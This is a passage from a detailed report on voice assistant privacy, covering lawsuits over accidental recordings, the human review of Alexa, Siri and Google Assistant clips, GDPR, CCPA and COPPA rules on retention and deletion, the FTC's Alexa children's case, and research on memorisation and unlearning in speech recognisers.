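In April 2026 the registrants asked the court to reinstate their consumer claim. They argued that the court had ignored evidence about how clearly Amazon disclosed accidental activations. Amazon opposed the request on 15 May, the latest development listed in Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

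### The Siri and Google Assistant settlements

Apple and Google settled similar lawsuits before any trial. Apple agreed to pay $95 million to people who said Siri had recorded their private conversations after activating by mistake. Some also alleged that they then saw advertisements for products they had discussed. Apple denied wrongdoing and said it had never used Siri data to build marketing profiles. The settlement covers devices that people owned between September 2014 and the end of 2024, and pays up to $20 per device for at most five devices. A federal judge in California approved it in 2025.

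Google also denied comparable allegations about Google Assistant, but agreed to pay $68 million to settle them. *Google Assistant $68M settlement claim deadline is here* (Weaver, 2026) reports that the settlement was still only proposed on 27 August 2026, hours before the deadline for claims. Neither settlement establishes how often the assistants woke by mistake or whether the companies broke the law. A company may settle a weak claim to avoid the cost of a trial and the risk of owing damages to millions of people.

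In a lawsuit filed in a California federal court in October 2026, a user of Meta's AI glasses alleges that they recorded several of his conversations although he had not said the wake words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. He wants to represent other users. People wear the glasses outside the home, so if they do activate by mistake, they could record colleagues, shop assistants and strangers on a train, who are even less likely than a guest in a kitchen to know that a voice assistant is nearby.

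## Letting people listen to and label recordings

Companies pay people to listen to some voice assistant recordings, including some that the assistant made by mistake. Few customers knew about this before 2019, because Amazon, Apple and Google did not plainly say that people listened to any of the recordings used to improve their assistants.

### What reviewers do

Most reviewers start with a clip and the recogniser's transcript of it. VRT NWS's *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room* reports that reviewers at Google corrected every detail of the transcript, including coughs, and noted whether the speaker was a man, a woman or a child. If reviewers didn't know how to spell a name or address, they looked it up on Google or Facebook.

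Other reviewers label what a command means. One Amazon worker in Boston searched recordings for "Taylor Swift" and marked that the speaker meant the musician, according to *Humans listen to Alexa's chats* (2019), the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's reprint of a Bloomberg report. Apple's reviewers graded whether the user had meant to wake Siri, whether Siri had recognized the request correctly and whether it had responded appropriately. For the insulin command, a transcriber would change "insulation" to "insulin", an annotator would mark "eight" as a time, and a grader would record that the user had woken the assistant deliberately and got the wrong reminder.

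Two Amazon reviewers in Bucharest described handling up to 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift, or about 32 seconds per clip. A former Siri contractor gave a similar figure, according to IAPP's *Former contractor offers details on listening to Siri recordings*.

A company can choose clips at random or pick the ones its software found difficult. Random clips show how well the assistant works overall. Difficult clips give reviewers more mistakes to correct, and VRT's sources said Google sent reviewers commands that its software had trouble with. Choosing difficult clips probably also brings in more accidental recordings. Amazon's reviewers each transcribed up to 100 accidental recordings a day, or roughly a tenth of their clips, and about 15% of the clips in VRT's sample were accidental. According to the figures in *Garner*, only about 1% of all Alexa recordings are. Older wake-word detectors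 may explain part of the gap, but reviewers seem to hear far more accidental recordings than a random sample would contain.

### Why companies considered review necessary

In July 2019, Google's *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data* called human review a critical part of building speech technology, especially for covering more languages and accents. Amazon describes it as standard industry practice. The EDPB accepts that training these systems requires some human work, but adds that this work raises questions about working conditions and safety.

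Google said that people reviewed around 0.2% of audio clips. Apple first told The Guardian that it used less than 1% of daily Siri activations, and a month later said it used less than 0.2% of requests. Amazon has described its sample only as "extremely small".

Even 0.2% reaches a lot of homes. A household that makes 240 recordings a month, the average implied by the *Garner* figures for Alexa, would have about six of them reviewed in a year:

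240 × 12 × 0.002 = 5.8

If the company chose clips at random, the chance that nobody heard any of that household's recordings during the year would be about 0.3%.

The percentage is also a poor guide to how many clips a company needs. Suppose it wants to know what share of commands its recogniser gets wrong. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

If 5% of commands have a mistake, a random sample of 10,000 clips measures that share with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, whether the company holds a million recordings or a billion. It would need more clips to measure each accent separately, and still more for training. Under GDPR's data minimisation principle, a company should be able to justify the number of clips it chose with this kind of calculation.

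Google's pause in human review is the best available test of whether such review is necessary. Google stopped review worldwide in July 2019 and didn't resume it until August 2020, according to The Verge's *Google is sending a complicated privacy email to everyone*. Google Assistant kept working in the meantime, which supports the EDPB's view that a company doesn't need to train on customers' recordings to provide the service. But Google still had years of earlier transcripts, and it doesn't appear to have published error rates that would show how the pause affected accuracy.

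### The disclosures of 2019

Bloomberg published its report on Alexa in April 2019, based on interviews with seven people who had worked on the programme. Amazon employed thousands of staff and contractors to improve Alexa, in places including Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania. They shared clips in internal chat rooms, for help with a word or because a recording was funny. Two workers believed they had heard a sexual assault. Employees in Romania who asked for guidance on such cases said they were told that it wasn't Amazon's job to interfere.

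Amazon replied that reviewers had no direct access to information that could identify a person or account. Bloomberg saw a screenshot that showed an account number, the device's serial number and the user's first name beside the recording. Customers could already refuse to let Amazon use their recordings to develop new features, but reviewers might still hear those recordings during routine checks.

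In July 2019 a worker at one of Google's subcontractors let VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, listen to more than 1,000 Google Assistant recordings. In 153 of them nobody had clearly said the wake word. These included bedroom conversations, arguments, parents talking to their children and work calls. Google had replaced user names with serial numbers, but VRT used addresses and other details in the recordings to find some of the speakers, who recognised their own voices or those of relatives.

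Google responded that the reviewer had broken its security rules. It also said that it told reviewers to transcribe only speech directed at Google and to leave out background conversations. That instruction limits what goes into the training data, but reviewers still have to hear a background conversation before they can leave it out.

Later that month a Siri contractor told The Guardian about recordings of medical consultations, apparent drug deals and couples having sex. The contractor named the Apple Watch and the HomePod speaker as the most frequent sources of accidental recordings. Apple said it did not associate requests with the user's Apple ID. The contractor said the recordings came with location, contact details and app data, which reviewers could use to check whether Siri had done what the user asked. Both statements can be true, since a recording without an Apple ID may still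 come with a contact's name. At the time, Siri users could avoid review only by turning Siri off.

Most of this evidence comes from a few workers, and nobody outside the companies could check how typical their examples were. VRT's report is the strongest of the three because its journalists heard the recordings themselves and confirmed some of them with the speakers. Apple and Google later settled lawsuits that followed these reports.

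### Hamburg's emergency procedure

Ireland's authority would normally lead a GDPR case against Google, whose European headquarters are in Dublin. Article 66 of GDPR lets another authority act first if people's rights need urgent protection. That authority can adopt provisional measures, including an order to stop using the data, but these apply only on its own territory and last at most three months. For longer measures, it must ask the EDPB for an urgent opinion or a binding decision.

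Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), which is responsible for Google's German office, told Google it intended to use this power. This was apparently the first use of Article 66, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google ordered to halt human review of voice AI recordings*. Google replied on 26 July that it had already stopped the reviews after learning of the leak. It then promised not to resume them anywhere in the EU for at least three months from 1 August, a much larger territory than a Hamburg order could have covered.

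Accounts differ on whether Hamburg issued an order. The Local's *Germany orders Google to stop listening in on audio recordings* (2019) reports, despite its headline, that Google acted before any order was issued. But HmbBfDI's annual report, *28. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2019* (2020), says the authority prohibited the reviews for three months and Google complied. It also lists the case among its audits, not in its chapter on binding orders and fines. Most likely, the authority opened proceedings to prohibit the reviews, and Google's undertaking made a formal order unnecessary.

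The case did not lead to a binding decision at European level. The EDPB adopted its first urgent binding decision in July 2021, in a different Hamburg case, about Facebook's use of WhatsApp data. Fortune's *Hamburg privacy watchdog moves to block expanded WhatsApp data transfers to Facebook* (2021) credits the threat of an order with stopping Google's reviews. If Google's dates are right, Google stopped them because of the leak, and Hamburg only secured a minimum length for the pause.

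For a restart, the authority also required Google to get active opt-in consent to store the audio and to warn users about false wakes and recordings they might not notice. European regulators agreed around the same time to write common guidance, which became the EDPB's 2021 guidelines on voice assistants.

### What the companies changed

Apple suspended its reviews and apologised. Apple's *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019) promised to stop keeping audio by default, to review audio only from people who opted in, and to let only Apple employees listen. Reviewers would try to delete any recording they found to be accidental. These rules still apply to audio in 2026. According to Apple's *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy*, recordings now carry a random identifier that changes several times an hour, replacing one that lasted six months.

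Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* says that Apple stores transcripts of Siri requests by default and may review a subset. So someone may read a command about insulin even if the user hasn't opted in to sharing audio, though nobody will listen to the recording. If the user has opted in, only Apple employees may listen to the audio, but Apple doesn't specify whether the "graders" who may review the other data are employees or contractors.

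Google said in September 2019, in *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant*, that it would store audio only for people who had opted in, and that existing users would have to confirm that choice before reviewers could hear their recordings. When it resumed reviews the next year, it switched off audio storage for every user until they opted in again. Google also said that it deleted accidental recordings as soon as its software recognised them. The software had presumably missed many of VRT's 153 clips, so this protection depends on how well it detects them.

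Google is replacing Google Assistant with its AI assistant Gemini, which has a similar setting for audio. In an email, *Important updates in Gemini Apps* (2025), Google told users that the setting was off by default and covered recordings made with the microphone button, as well as audio, video and shared screens from live conversations. Human reviewers help Google use people's activity to improve its services, and Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to outside companies. Google's help pages treat the audio setting separately from the setting that controls whether Google keeps a user's activity, so refusing audio review does not necessarily stop reviewers from seeing the text of a conversation.

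From 2 August 2019, Amazon let customers opt out of having their recordings included in the pool that its workers might hear, as Day reported in *Amazon Alexa users can opt out of human review*. The setting that allowed review was on by default. In 2026, Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, which also cover Alexa+, still say that customers can manage this use of their recordings, and now state openly that people review a sample. If review is also on by default in Germany, it falls short of the consent that the EDPB expects.

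With Alexa+, reviewers may also check whether an answer was accurate, appropriate and "properly personalized". Judging personalisation probably requires knowing something about the customer, so this kind of review may reveal more than correcting a transcript does. If customers choose not to save recordings, Amazon still keeps transcripts for 30 days after a conversation ends and may use them to improve its services.

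The three companies' positions in 2026 compare as follows:

| | Apple | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of audio | Opt-in | Opt-in | Opt-out |
| Who may listen | Employees only | Reviewers, including outside companies | Not specified; staff and contractors in 2019 |
| Accidental recordings | Reviewers try to delete those they find | Software deletes those it detects | Kept like other recordings; customers can delete them |
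| Review of text | Some transcripts, by default | Chats that Google uses to improve its services | Part of the sample of interactions |

### The French investigation into Siri

In October 2025 the Paris public prosecutor opened an investigation into Apple's collection of Siri recordings and assigned it to the French police's cybercrime office. It followed a February 2025 complaint by the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group. The complaint relied on Thomas Le Bonniec, who had reviewed Siri recordings for an Apple contractor in Ireland in 2019 and had written to Europe's privacy regulators about it in 2020.

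The investigation is criminal, so French prosecutors don't have to wait for Ireland's privacy authority. Apple responded by citing its published privacy commitments, which don't address whether users in 2019 had agreed to let contractors listen. No charges or findings appear to have been made public by December 2026.

### How to run a review

A company reviewing German recordings should sample only from users who have agreed to human review, and leave out recordings its server has already identified as false wakes. It should keep the random clips it uses for measurement separate from the difficult ones it uses for training. Mixing them will make the recogniser look worse than it is, and the company won't be able to tell whether it has improved.

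Before anyone listens, the company should remove the user's name, account number, device serial number and location, and give each clip its own random code so that reviewers can't link clips from the same person. Bloomberg's screenshot shows how easily a first name can be left in. Software can also mute names, addresses and phone numbers in the audio, but it will miss some, particularly those the recogniser misheard. Reviewers who search online for the spelling of a name may identify the speaker by accident, so the company could give them an offline list of places, businesses and common surnames.

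Access controls need to account for reviewers who may misuse their legitimate access. Amazon told Bloomberg that it used multi-factor authentication, encryption and audits. These keep strangers out but would not stop an authorised worker from playing recordings to a journalist. Limiting each reviewer to a small queue of clips, blocking downloads and logging every playback would reduce what one person can leak. The system should not include a chat room where staff share amusing recordings.

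If a contractor reviews the recordings, Article 28 of GDPR requires a contract that limits it to the company's instructions, binds its workers to confidentiality, and gives the company a right to audit. The contractor needs permission to pass the work to another firm, and must delete or return the recordings when the work ends. The EDPB also expects companies to maintain the same level of protection when they use services outside the European Economic Area, which would include reviewers in India or Costa Rica. Apple's rule that only employees may hear audio reduces the number of companies involved, but employees can recognise the voice of someone they know as easily as contractors can.

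Reviewers also need a procedure for clips they should not have received. Someone who hears an accidental recording or a guest's voice should be able to stop listening, mark the clip for deletion and move on without missing a target. The Siri contractor said that staff could report such recordings only as a technical problem. VRT's source heard a woman in distress and had no clear guidelines on what to do. A company should decide in advance who handles possible emergencies, and check whether it can still trace a recording to a household after removing the identifiers.

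Finally, the company has to tell users that people may listen. Before April 2019, Amazon told customers roughly that it used their requests to train its systems, which let them assume that only machines were involved.

### What opt-in does to the training speech

Requiring people to opt in reduces the number of recordings, but this may hardly matter for human review, which needs relatively few. If a company had ten million households each making 240 recordings a month, it would collect 2.4 billion a month and could review 0.2% of them, or 4.8 million. If only 1% of households opted in, it would still have 24 million recordings to choose from, five times as many as it reviewed. Quantity matters more for training on machine-made transcripts, because human labour doesn't limit how many recordings can be used.

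The mix of speakers is a bigger concern. Suppose people with a particular regional accent make up 10% of customers, and 5% of them opt in, compared with 10% of everyone else. Their share of the available recordings falls to:

(0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 5.3%

If the recogniser's word error rate is 15% for this group and 5% for the others, its true average is 6%, assuming everyone speaks equally often. Measured only on the people who opted in, the average would be about 5.5%. The company would have fewer examples of the accent its recogniser handles worst, and its test would underestimate the error rate.

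None of the three companies appears to have published how many users opt in or how they differ from those who don't. The nearest good evidence is from medicine, where Kho and colleagues (2009) reviewed 17 studies that asked patients for permission to use their medical records. Patients who agreed differed from those who refused in characteristics such as age, income and health, but the direction and size of the differences varied between studies. A company therefore can't assume that the skew in its own data will be small, or correct for it using differences measured in somebody else's.

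An opt-out system has its own selection problem, because people who don't know about the setting stay in the pool. The pool represents customers better partly because many of them never made a choice. *How to Make GDPR a Threat Again* (Horn, Hoffmann and Waldecker) discusses interviews with smart speaker users, most of whom did not know they could review or delete their recordings.

A company can correct its measurements by giving more weight to groups that opt in less often. In the example above, each recording with the regional accent would count twice as much as the others, which brings the measured error rate back to 6%. This works only if people with that accent who opt in speak much like those who refuse. The company also has to know how common the accent is among all its customers, and it can't find out by listening to the people who refused. It could estimate this with a voluntary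 survey.

Weighting also can't make up for commands that nobody contributed. People who use an assistant to manage an illness have more reason than most to refuse, and if many of them do, the recogniser will have fewer examples of words like "insulin" to learn from.

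## Retention, deletion and what stays in a trained model

A user who agreed to training may later ask the company to delete their recordings. The company can erase an audio file in seconds, but training on that file has already changed the recogniser's parameters, and nobody can isolate the recording's effect on them.

### How long a company may keep recordings

Article 5(1)(e) of GDPR lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purposes require, but sets no fixed period. The EDPB expects a separate period for each type of data and each purpose, and tells companies to ask whether they still need the audio once they have the transcript. Setting the insulin reminder requires the audio for only a few seconds. Training justifies a longer period if the user has agreed to it, because reviewers need time to correct the transcript. Engineers also need a fixed set of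 test recordings to compare versions of the recogniser, which justifies keeping some thousands of clips but not the whole archive.

Some voice assistants have kept recordings and transcripts until users deleted them. The EDPB considers this a breach of GDPR, because a company must set and enforce its own retention limit even if users can delete their data. A company also may not nudge people into keeping their data with vague warnings that the assistant will get worse. It has to explain the effect of deletion in clear and measurable terms. For a general recogniser trained on millions of clips, losing one household's recordings would have almost no effect.

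Section 1798.100 of the CCPA limits the retention period a company can set in its notice. The company may not keep personal information longer than is reasonably necessary for the disclosed purpose. A company that lists training as a purpose can defend a longer period, but probably not an unlimited one.

### What a deletion request covers

Under Article 17 of GDPR, people can have their data erased in several cases, including when the company no longer needs the data, has used it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn and the company has no other legal ground for using the data. The company normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or for a legal claim. For example, if a user bought a television by voice, the company may keep a minimal record for tax purposes but may not train on it. The EDPB wants everyone, including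 guests, to be able to request deletion by voice, and expects the company to delete the transcript along with the audio.

Section 1798.105 of the CCPA gives Californians a similar right, with a deadline of 45 days that the company can extend once by 45 more. The right covers only information that the company collected from the person. That includes the recording and almost certainly the transcript, but a company could argue that its inference that the user has diabetes is not covered. The company must also tell its contractors to delete the recording.

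Two of the section's eight exceptions could matter for training. The first lets a company keep what it reasonably needs to repair errors that impair existing functions. This is a fair reason to keep the clip in which "insulin" became "insulation" until engineers have fixed the problem, but not to keep every clip in case it contains an error. The second covers purely internal uses that match the person's expectations and the context in which they provided the information. That wording is close to California's general test for training, so a company that trains without consent might use it to refuse deletion. If regulators accepted this, the right to delete would mean little for voice recordings. No public decision appears to settle the point.

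### Following one request through the company's systems

Suppose the user in Germany opted in to training and human review, gave the insulin command in March, and asks the company in September to delete everything. By then the command may exist in five places:

| Place | What the company should do | How deletion can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Audio in the user's history | Erase it | Copies remain in secondary storage that the request does not reach |
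| Transcript | Erase it with the audio | The company treats the text as a separate record |
| Labelled training set | Erase the clip, its features and the corrected transcript, including contractors' copies | Nobody can tell which clip is the user's |
| Backups | Let them expire, and repeat the deletion after any restore | A restored backup brings the recording back |
| Trained recogniser | Leave the recording out of further training | The parameters may still hold traces of it |

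Good privacy practice can make it harder to delete a user's clips from the training set. Replacing account numbers with random codes helps hide users' identities from curious reviewers, but if the company then destroys the key linking codes to accounts, it can't find a user's clips. Article 11 of GDPR partly allows this, since a company that can no longer identify someone does not have to erase their data unless the person supplies enough information to identify them. It is better to keep the key in a separate, restricted system for as long as the clips exist.

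GDPR has no exception to its deletion rules for backups. California's regulations let a company delay deleting data in a backup until it restores the backup or next uses it for a commercial purpose.

The EDPB's 2021 guidelines state that if a user withdraws consent, the company must stop training on the recordings but does not have to delete a speech recognition model it has already trained. This fits GDPR's rule that withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful. But the EDPB also tells companies to make sure their models do not contain personal data, so the guidelines give a company less support for keeping a model that contains some.

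### The Alexa children's case

In May 2023 the US Department of Justice sued Amazon over several of these failures on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, which held their names, birth dates and genders, according to the department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023). Amazon kept children's recordings and transcripts indefinitely by default, even if a child had not used Alexa for years. In September 2019, two months after the FTC first demanded information, Amazon added an option to delete recordings automatically after three or 18 months, but left the default unchanged.

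Amazon said it kept the recordings to respond to commands, to let parents review the recordings, and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The Department of Justice replied that responding takes a few seconds and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping recordings forever. It did not dispute that the recordings were useful. Children's speech differs from adults', so the recordings were valuable for teaching Alexa to understand children.

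The complaint also alleges that deletion did not work as Amazon described. According to the complaint, until mid-2019, when a user deleted a recording, the audio and text disappeared from the screen, but Amazon retained the transcript and kept using it to improve its products. The court in *Garner* later assumed this without deciding it. The complaint further alleges that about 30,000 employees had access to users' voice recordings between August 2018 and September 2019, and that about half of them had no business need for it.

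In February 2018 Amazon discovered that location data from the Alexa app remained in secondary storage after users had asked for it to be deleted. Amazon recorded the problem as fixed that October, found in April 2019 that it was not, and took corrective action that September. It kept finding new deletion errors until early 2022. Employees regularly used the data in secondary storage to improve Alexa.

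Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations and paid $25 million, or about $31 for each child's profile. Based on the annual revenue given in the complaint, Amazon takes in that much in roughly 35 minutes. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2023) also requires Amazon to identify children's profiles unused for 18 months and delete the personal information in them within 90 days, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child returns. Amazon must honour deletion requests for audio and transcripts, and must not misrepresent how long it keeps them or who can access them.

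According to the FTC, Samuel Levine, then head of its consumer protection bureau, said when the settlement was announced that COPPA does not let companies keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms". The order is more lenient towards training than his statement suggests. It bars Amazon from using deleted information to create or improve a "data product", which includes any model, but the ban does not affect models that Amazon created before it processed the deletion.

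The relevant date is when Amazon deletes the data, not when the parent asks it to. Suppose a parent asked Amazon in 2018 to delete a child's recordings, and Amazon kept the transcripts, trained a model on them in 2020 and erased them in 2023. Under this part of the order, Amazon could keep using the 2020 model. A company that deletes late can therefore keep more of the benefit of the data than one that deletes promptly.

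### The children's privacy law and its 2025 amendments

COPPA, the law behind the case, dates from 1998, and the FTC sets out its detailed requirements in the COPPA Rule. The rule covers companies whose online services are aimed at children under 13, and companies that know their services are collecting personal information from a child under 13, which includes any audio file of the child's voice. These companies must get parents' consent, let parents review and delete the information, and keep it only as long as reasonably necessary.

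The amendments in the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) took effect on 23 June 2025, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of them. The rule's definition of personal information now includes biometric identifiers that can be used to recognise someone automatically, and Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)* lists voiceprints among the examples. The FTC dropped its proposal to also include any data derived from a voice, which could have covered the numerical features that speech recognisers ordinarily use.

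The rule now expressly bans keeping children's information indefinitely. A company must publish a written policy that gives its reasons for keeping the information and a timeframe for deleting it. Amazon's old default would break the rule today, regardless of what counts as reasonably necessary.

The main change for training is that parents must give separate consent before a company discloses a child's information for purposes that are not "integral" to its service (Alston & Bird, *FTC Publishes Amendments to COPPA Rule*). When it adopted the amendments, the FTC said that disclosing a child's information to a third party to train AI is not integral. A company that trains only its own recogniser makes no such disclosure, so it needs the usual parental consent but not the separate one.

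The amended rule also lets a company collect a recording of a child's voice without parental consent if it uses the recording only to answer the child's request, collects no other personal information with it, and deletes it immediately afterwards. A company that wants to train on the recording can't use this exception.

### How researchers test what a recogniser has memorised

A speech recogniser is meant to learn general links between sounds and words, but it may also memorise particular recordings. A correct transcript of a training clip could result from either, so researchers test for memorisation with audio from which nobody could work out the right words.

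In *Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, Amid, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) tested whether a speech recogniser would reveal names from its training data. They trained the model on about 1,000 hours of audiobooks, then took some 9,600 training clips in which a name followed the word "mister". They replaced each name, and a tenth of a second on either side, with silence or noise and had the model transcribe the clips. In one example, the clip contained "mister", a burst of noise and "was somehow", and the model filled the gap with "havisham". The missing name was "soames", but "havisham" appeared elsewhere in the training data.

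With silence in the gap, the model returned the correct name for 11.8% of the training clips and some name from the training data for 55.2%. The second figure is weaker evidence of memorisation, because the model also produced a training-set name for 49.1% of clips it had not been trained on, as a name usually follows "mister". It gave the correct name for only 0.9% of those unfamiliar clips. The length of the gap also helped the model identify the name. When the researchers used gaps of a fixed length, accuracy on the training clips fell to about 6%.

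The same attack on a voice assistant's model might use a recording of "remind Mister ... to take his insulin", with a gap in place of the name. A model that filled in the right name would reveal a customer's health data. However, the attacker would have to know or guess the rest of the sentence and could not be sure that the name was right.

Deleting a transcript but keeping the audio for training doesn't fully protect what the person said. Many recent recognisers are first trained on large amounts of audio without transcripts, and a model can memorise names from that audio. In *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024) trained a model with 600 million parameters on untranscribed audiobooks, then taught it to transcribe using clips from which they had filtered out names that followed a title. The model still filled in the correct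 name for about 1.5% of the masked clips. Among the more plausible answers, up to 8.5% were correct.

Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, altered the speed of speech instead. They used a synthesiser to produce seven-word strings of random words at four times normal speed, and added each clip to the training data between one and 16 times. A recogniser that had never trained on such clips got almost every character wrong, so a correct transcript was good evidence of memorisation. They measured it with this formula:

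exposure = log₂(N) − log₂(rank)

N is the number of similar clips that were not in the training data, here 20,000, and rank is the training clip's position among them when sorted by accuracy. A clip in the middle, at rank 10,000, has an exposure of 1, about what chance would produce. A clip at the top has the maximum exposure, 14.3. In the larger of two models, clips that appeared 16 times in the training data almost always reached this maximum.

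Repetition matters for voice assistants because people repeat themselves. Someone who asks for the same reminder every evening produces hundreds of near-copies in a year. A company can limit the number of clips it takes from each household, and it can also change the training:

| Defence | Memorisation | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names after titles (Amid and colleagues) | Correct names fell from 11.8% to 0% | 2.0% to 2.1% |
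| Silencing random words and adding noise (Amid and colleagues) | From 11.8% to 0.3% with silence in the gap, but only from 7.9% to 5.9% with noise | 2.0% to 2.1% |
| Removing clips with names (Jagielski and colleagues) | From about 1.5% to 0.3% or less | 4.0% to 4.4% |
| Limiting each clip's effect on the model (Wang and colleagues, larger model) | Exposure fell to about 1 | 4.00% to 4.09% |

Removing names protects only against the leak the company anticipated, and a filter for names would leave addresses and illnesses in place. Limiting the effect of each clip protects against more kinds of leak. It roughly halved training speed, but a version that limits the average effect of small groups of clips avoided the slowdown and gave nearly the same protection. Neither version offers a mathematical guarantee, which would require differential privacy.

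These experiments used audiobooks and synthetic speech, and the recogniser in a commercial voice assistant will have been trained on far more audio, so the percentages are not estimates for Alexa or Siri. No company appears to have published a similar test of a commercial assistant's recogniser.

### Whether users can find out if a model learned from them

The latest research addresses the simpler question of whether anyone can tell if a particular recording was in the training data. For models that produce speech, this is often possible. *Hearing the Whispers* (2026) found that it was possible to identify both the speakers and the individual recordings used to adapt speech synthesisers to a set of voices, and that speakers were easier to detect.

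Detecting whether a recording was used in training is much harder for models that take in speech and return text. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AudioTrace*, collected 1,285 YouTube recordings published in 2026 and trained three older audio models on some of them. Existing detection methods did little better than guessing. Their own method has the model write questions about a recording and then measures how confidently it answers them. When a recording from the training data was compared with one from outside it, this method rated the training recording as more familiar 60% of the time (a score of 0.60), compared with 50% for guessing.

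This is mildly reassuring about leaks, but it makes enforcement harder. A user who suspects that Amazon or Google trained on a deleted recording has almost no way to prove it from the model's behaviour. The method also needs the probability of each word in the answer, which a smart speaker does not provide. To check, regulators would have to inspect the company's training records.

### When a trained model is itself personal data

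If a model contains personal data, keeping and using the model is processing under GDPR, and the right to erasure could apply to the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, because they break text into fragments and keep only the statistical relationships between them. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB declined to accept this as a general rule. It considers a model anonymous only if it is very unlikely that the personal data of anyone in the training data could be extracted directly from the model or come out in response to queries, even by accident. The test covers only methods that someone is reasonably likely to use, as it does for other data.

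A model built to imitate a particular person's voice can never pass this test. An ordinary speech recogniser might pass, but the company that built it needs evidence. The EDPB looks at what data the company selected, how it limited memorisation and how the model resisted known attacks. A company could run the masking test on its own training clips, masking names, addresses and medicines in turn. Regulators may treat a lack of documentation as a breach in itself.

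An attack success rate of 11.8% would be hard to call insignificant. A rate near zero would support a claim of anonymity, but only against the attacks the company tried.

California addressed the same question in its definition of personal information. Assembly Bill 1008, signed in September 2024 and in force since January 2025, lists the formats in which personal information can exist, including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The word "capable" could make California's test stricter than the European one, which disregards insignificant risks. But the output must still be information that someone could reasonably link to a person or household. A full name that the model completes in a sentence about insulin might qualify as personal information, though "Soames" on its own probably would not.

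Neither the amendment nor CalPrivacy's regulations explain how a company should delete one person's information from a model. A company could reasonably start by blocking the output and leaving the recording out of the next model's training data, but it can't be certain that this is enough.

### What follows from unlawful training

A company that never had valid consent is in a worse position than one whose users later withdrew it, and Opinion 28/2024 distinguishes three situations:

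- If the model contains personal data and the same company uses it, regulators must decide case by case whether the unlawful training also makes the later use unlawful.
- If another company uses such a model, it should first have made a reasonable check of whether the developer trained it lawfully.
- If the model is truly anonymous, GDPR no longer applies to the model, and the unlawful training does not affect its later use. GDPR still applies to new commands that users give it.

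Regulators can still punish a company for unlawful training if it makes the model anonymous afterwards, though the last rule seems to reward that approach. The EDPB lists fines, temporary limits on processing and deletion of the unlawful part of the training data as possible measures. If deleting only that part is impossible, regulators can order the company to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided that this is proportionate.

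### Retraining, unlearning and deleting a model

The surest way to remove a recording's influence and still have a recogniser is to train a new one from scratch without that recording. This also takes the most computing time. If the company instead starts from the old model's parameters, the new version can retain the recording's influence.

A company can reduce the retraining needed after a deletion by dividing its data into, for example, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining their results. Deleting one person's recordings then requires retraining only a twentieth of the system, provided they are all in the same part. But if 100 people ask for deletion and each person's recordings were assigned to a part at random, the chance that any given part needs no retraining is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. A large maker of voice assistants would therefore have to collect requests and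 retrain at intervals, as it may do anyway to keep the recogniser current.

Machine unlearning tries to avoid retraining by adjusting the existing model until it behaves as though it had never seen the data. Ok, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR*, compared several methods on a recogniser trained on 100 speakers, five of whom it had to forget. They used an attacker model that looks inside the recogniser for signs that a speaker was in the training data. The goal is to match the model retrained without the five speakers:

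| Model | Attacker's score on the forgotten speakers | Word error rate, forgotten speakers | Word error rate, new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.1% | 8.90% | 7.69% |
| Retrained without them | 52.7% | 11.05% | 7.06% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.4% | 99.61% | 6.57% |
| The researchers' method | 52.6% | 9.55% | 7.30% |

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse on the clips to forget, making their correct transcripts less likely. It left the recogniser unable to understand the five speakers at all, while the attacker's score went up. This would be a bad result for deletion requests, because a user who asks for deletion still wants the assistant to set reminders. However, *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025), which removes one speaker from a small recogniser, suggests that some people may want a system to be unable to transcribe their voice.

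Ok and colleagues' method scrambles the internal patterns the model uses to distinguish the five speakers, while continuing normal training on everyone else. The attacker's score is almost the same for this model as for a retrained one. But this model still transcribes the five speakers better than the retrained model does, so it may retain some information about them. The experiment can't rule this out, because it used only five speakers reading aloud and one simple attacker.

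Unlearning also conflicts with the retention rules. *Retain-Free Machine Unlearning for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Ren, Rammohan and colleagues, 2025) notes that most methods need the rest of the training data. The company may have rightly deleted that data. The paper offers an alternative that needs only the clips to be forgotten, but tests it on recognising emotions, not words.

Compared by cost and certainty, the options are:

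| Remedy | Cost | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | High, and needs the remaining data | Complete, if the new model takes nothing from the old one |
| Unlearning | Much lower | Only as good as the tests; no proof of removal |
| Deleting the model | Little computing, but the company loses the model until it builds another | Complete for that model, but not for copies or other models built from it |

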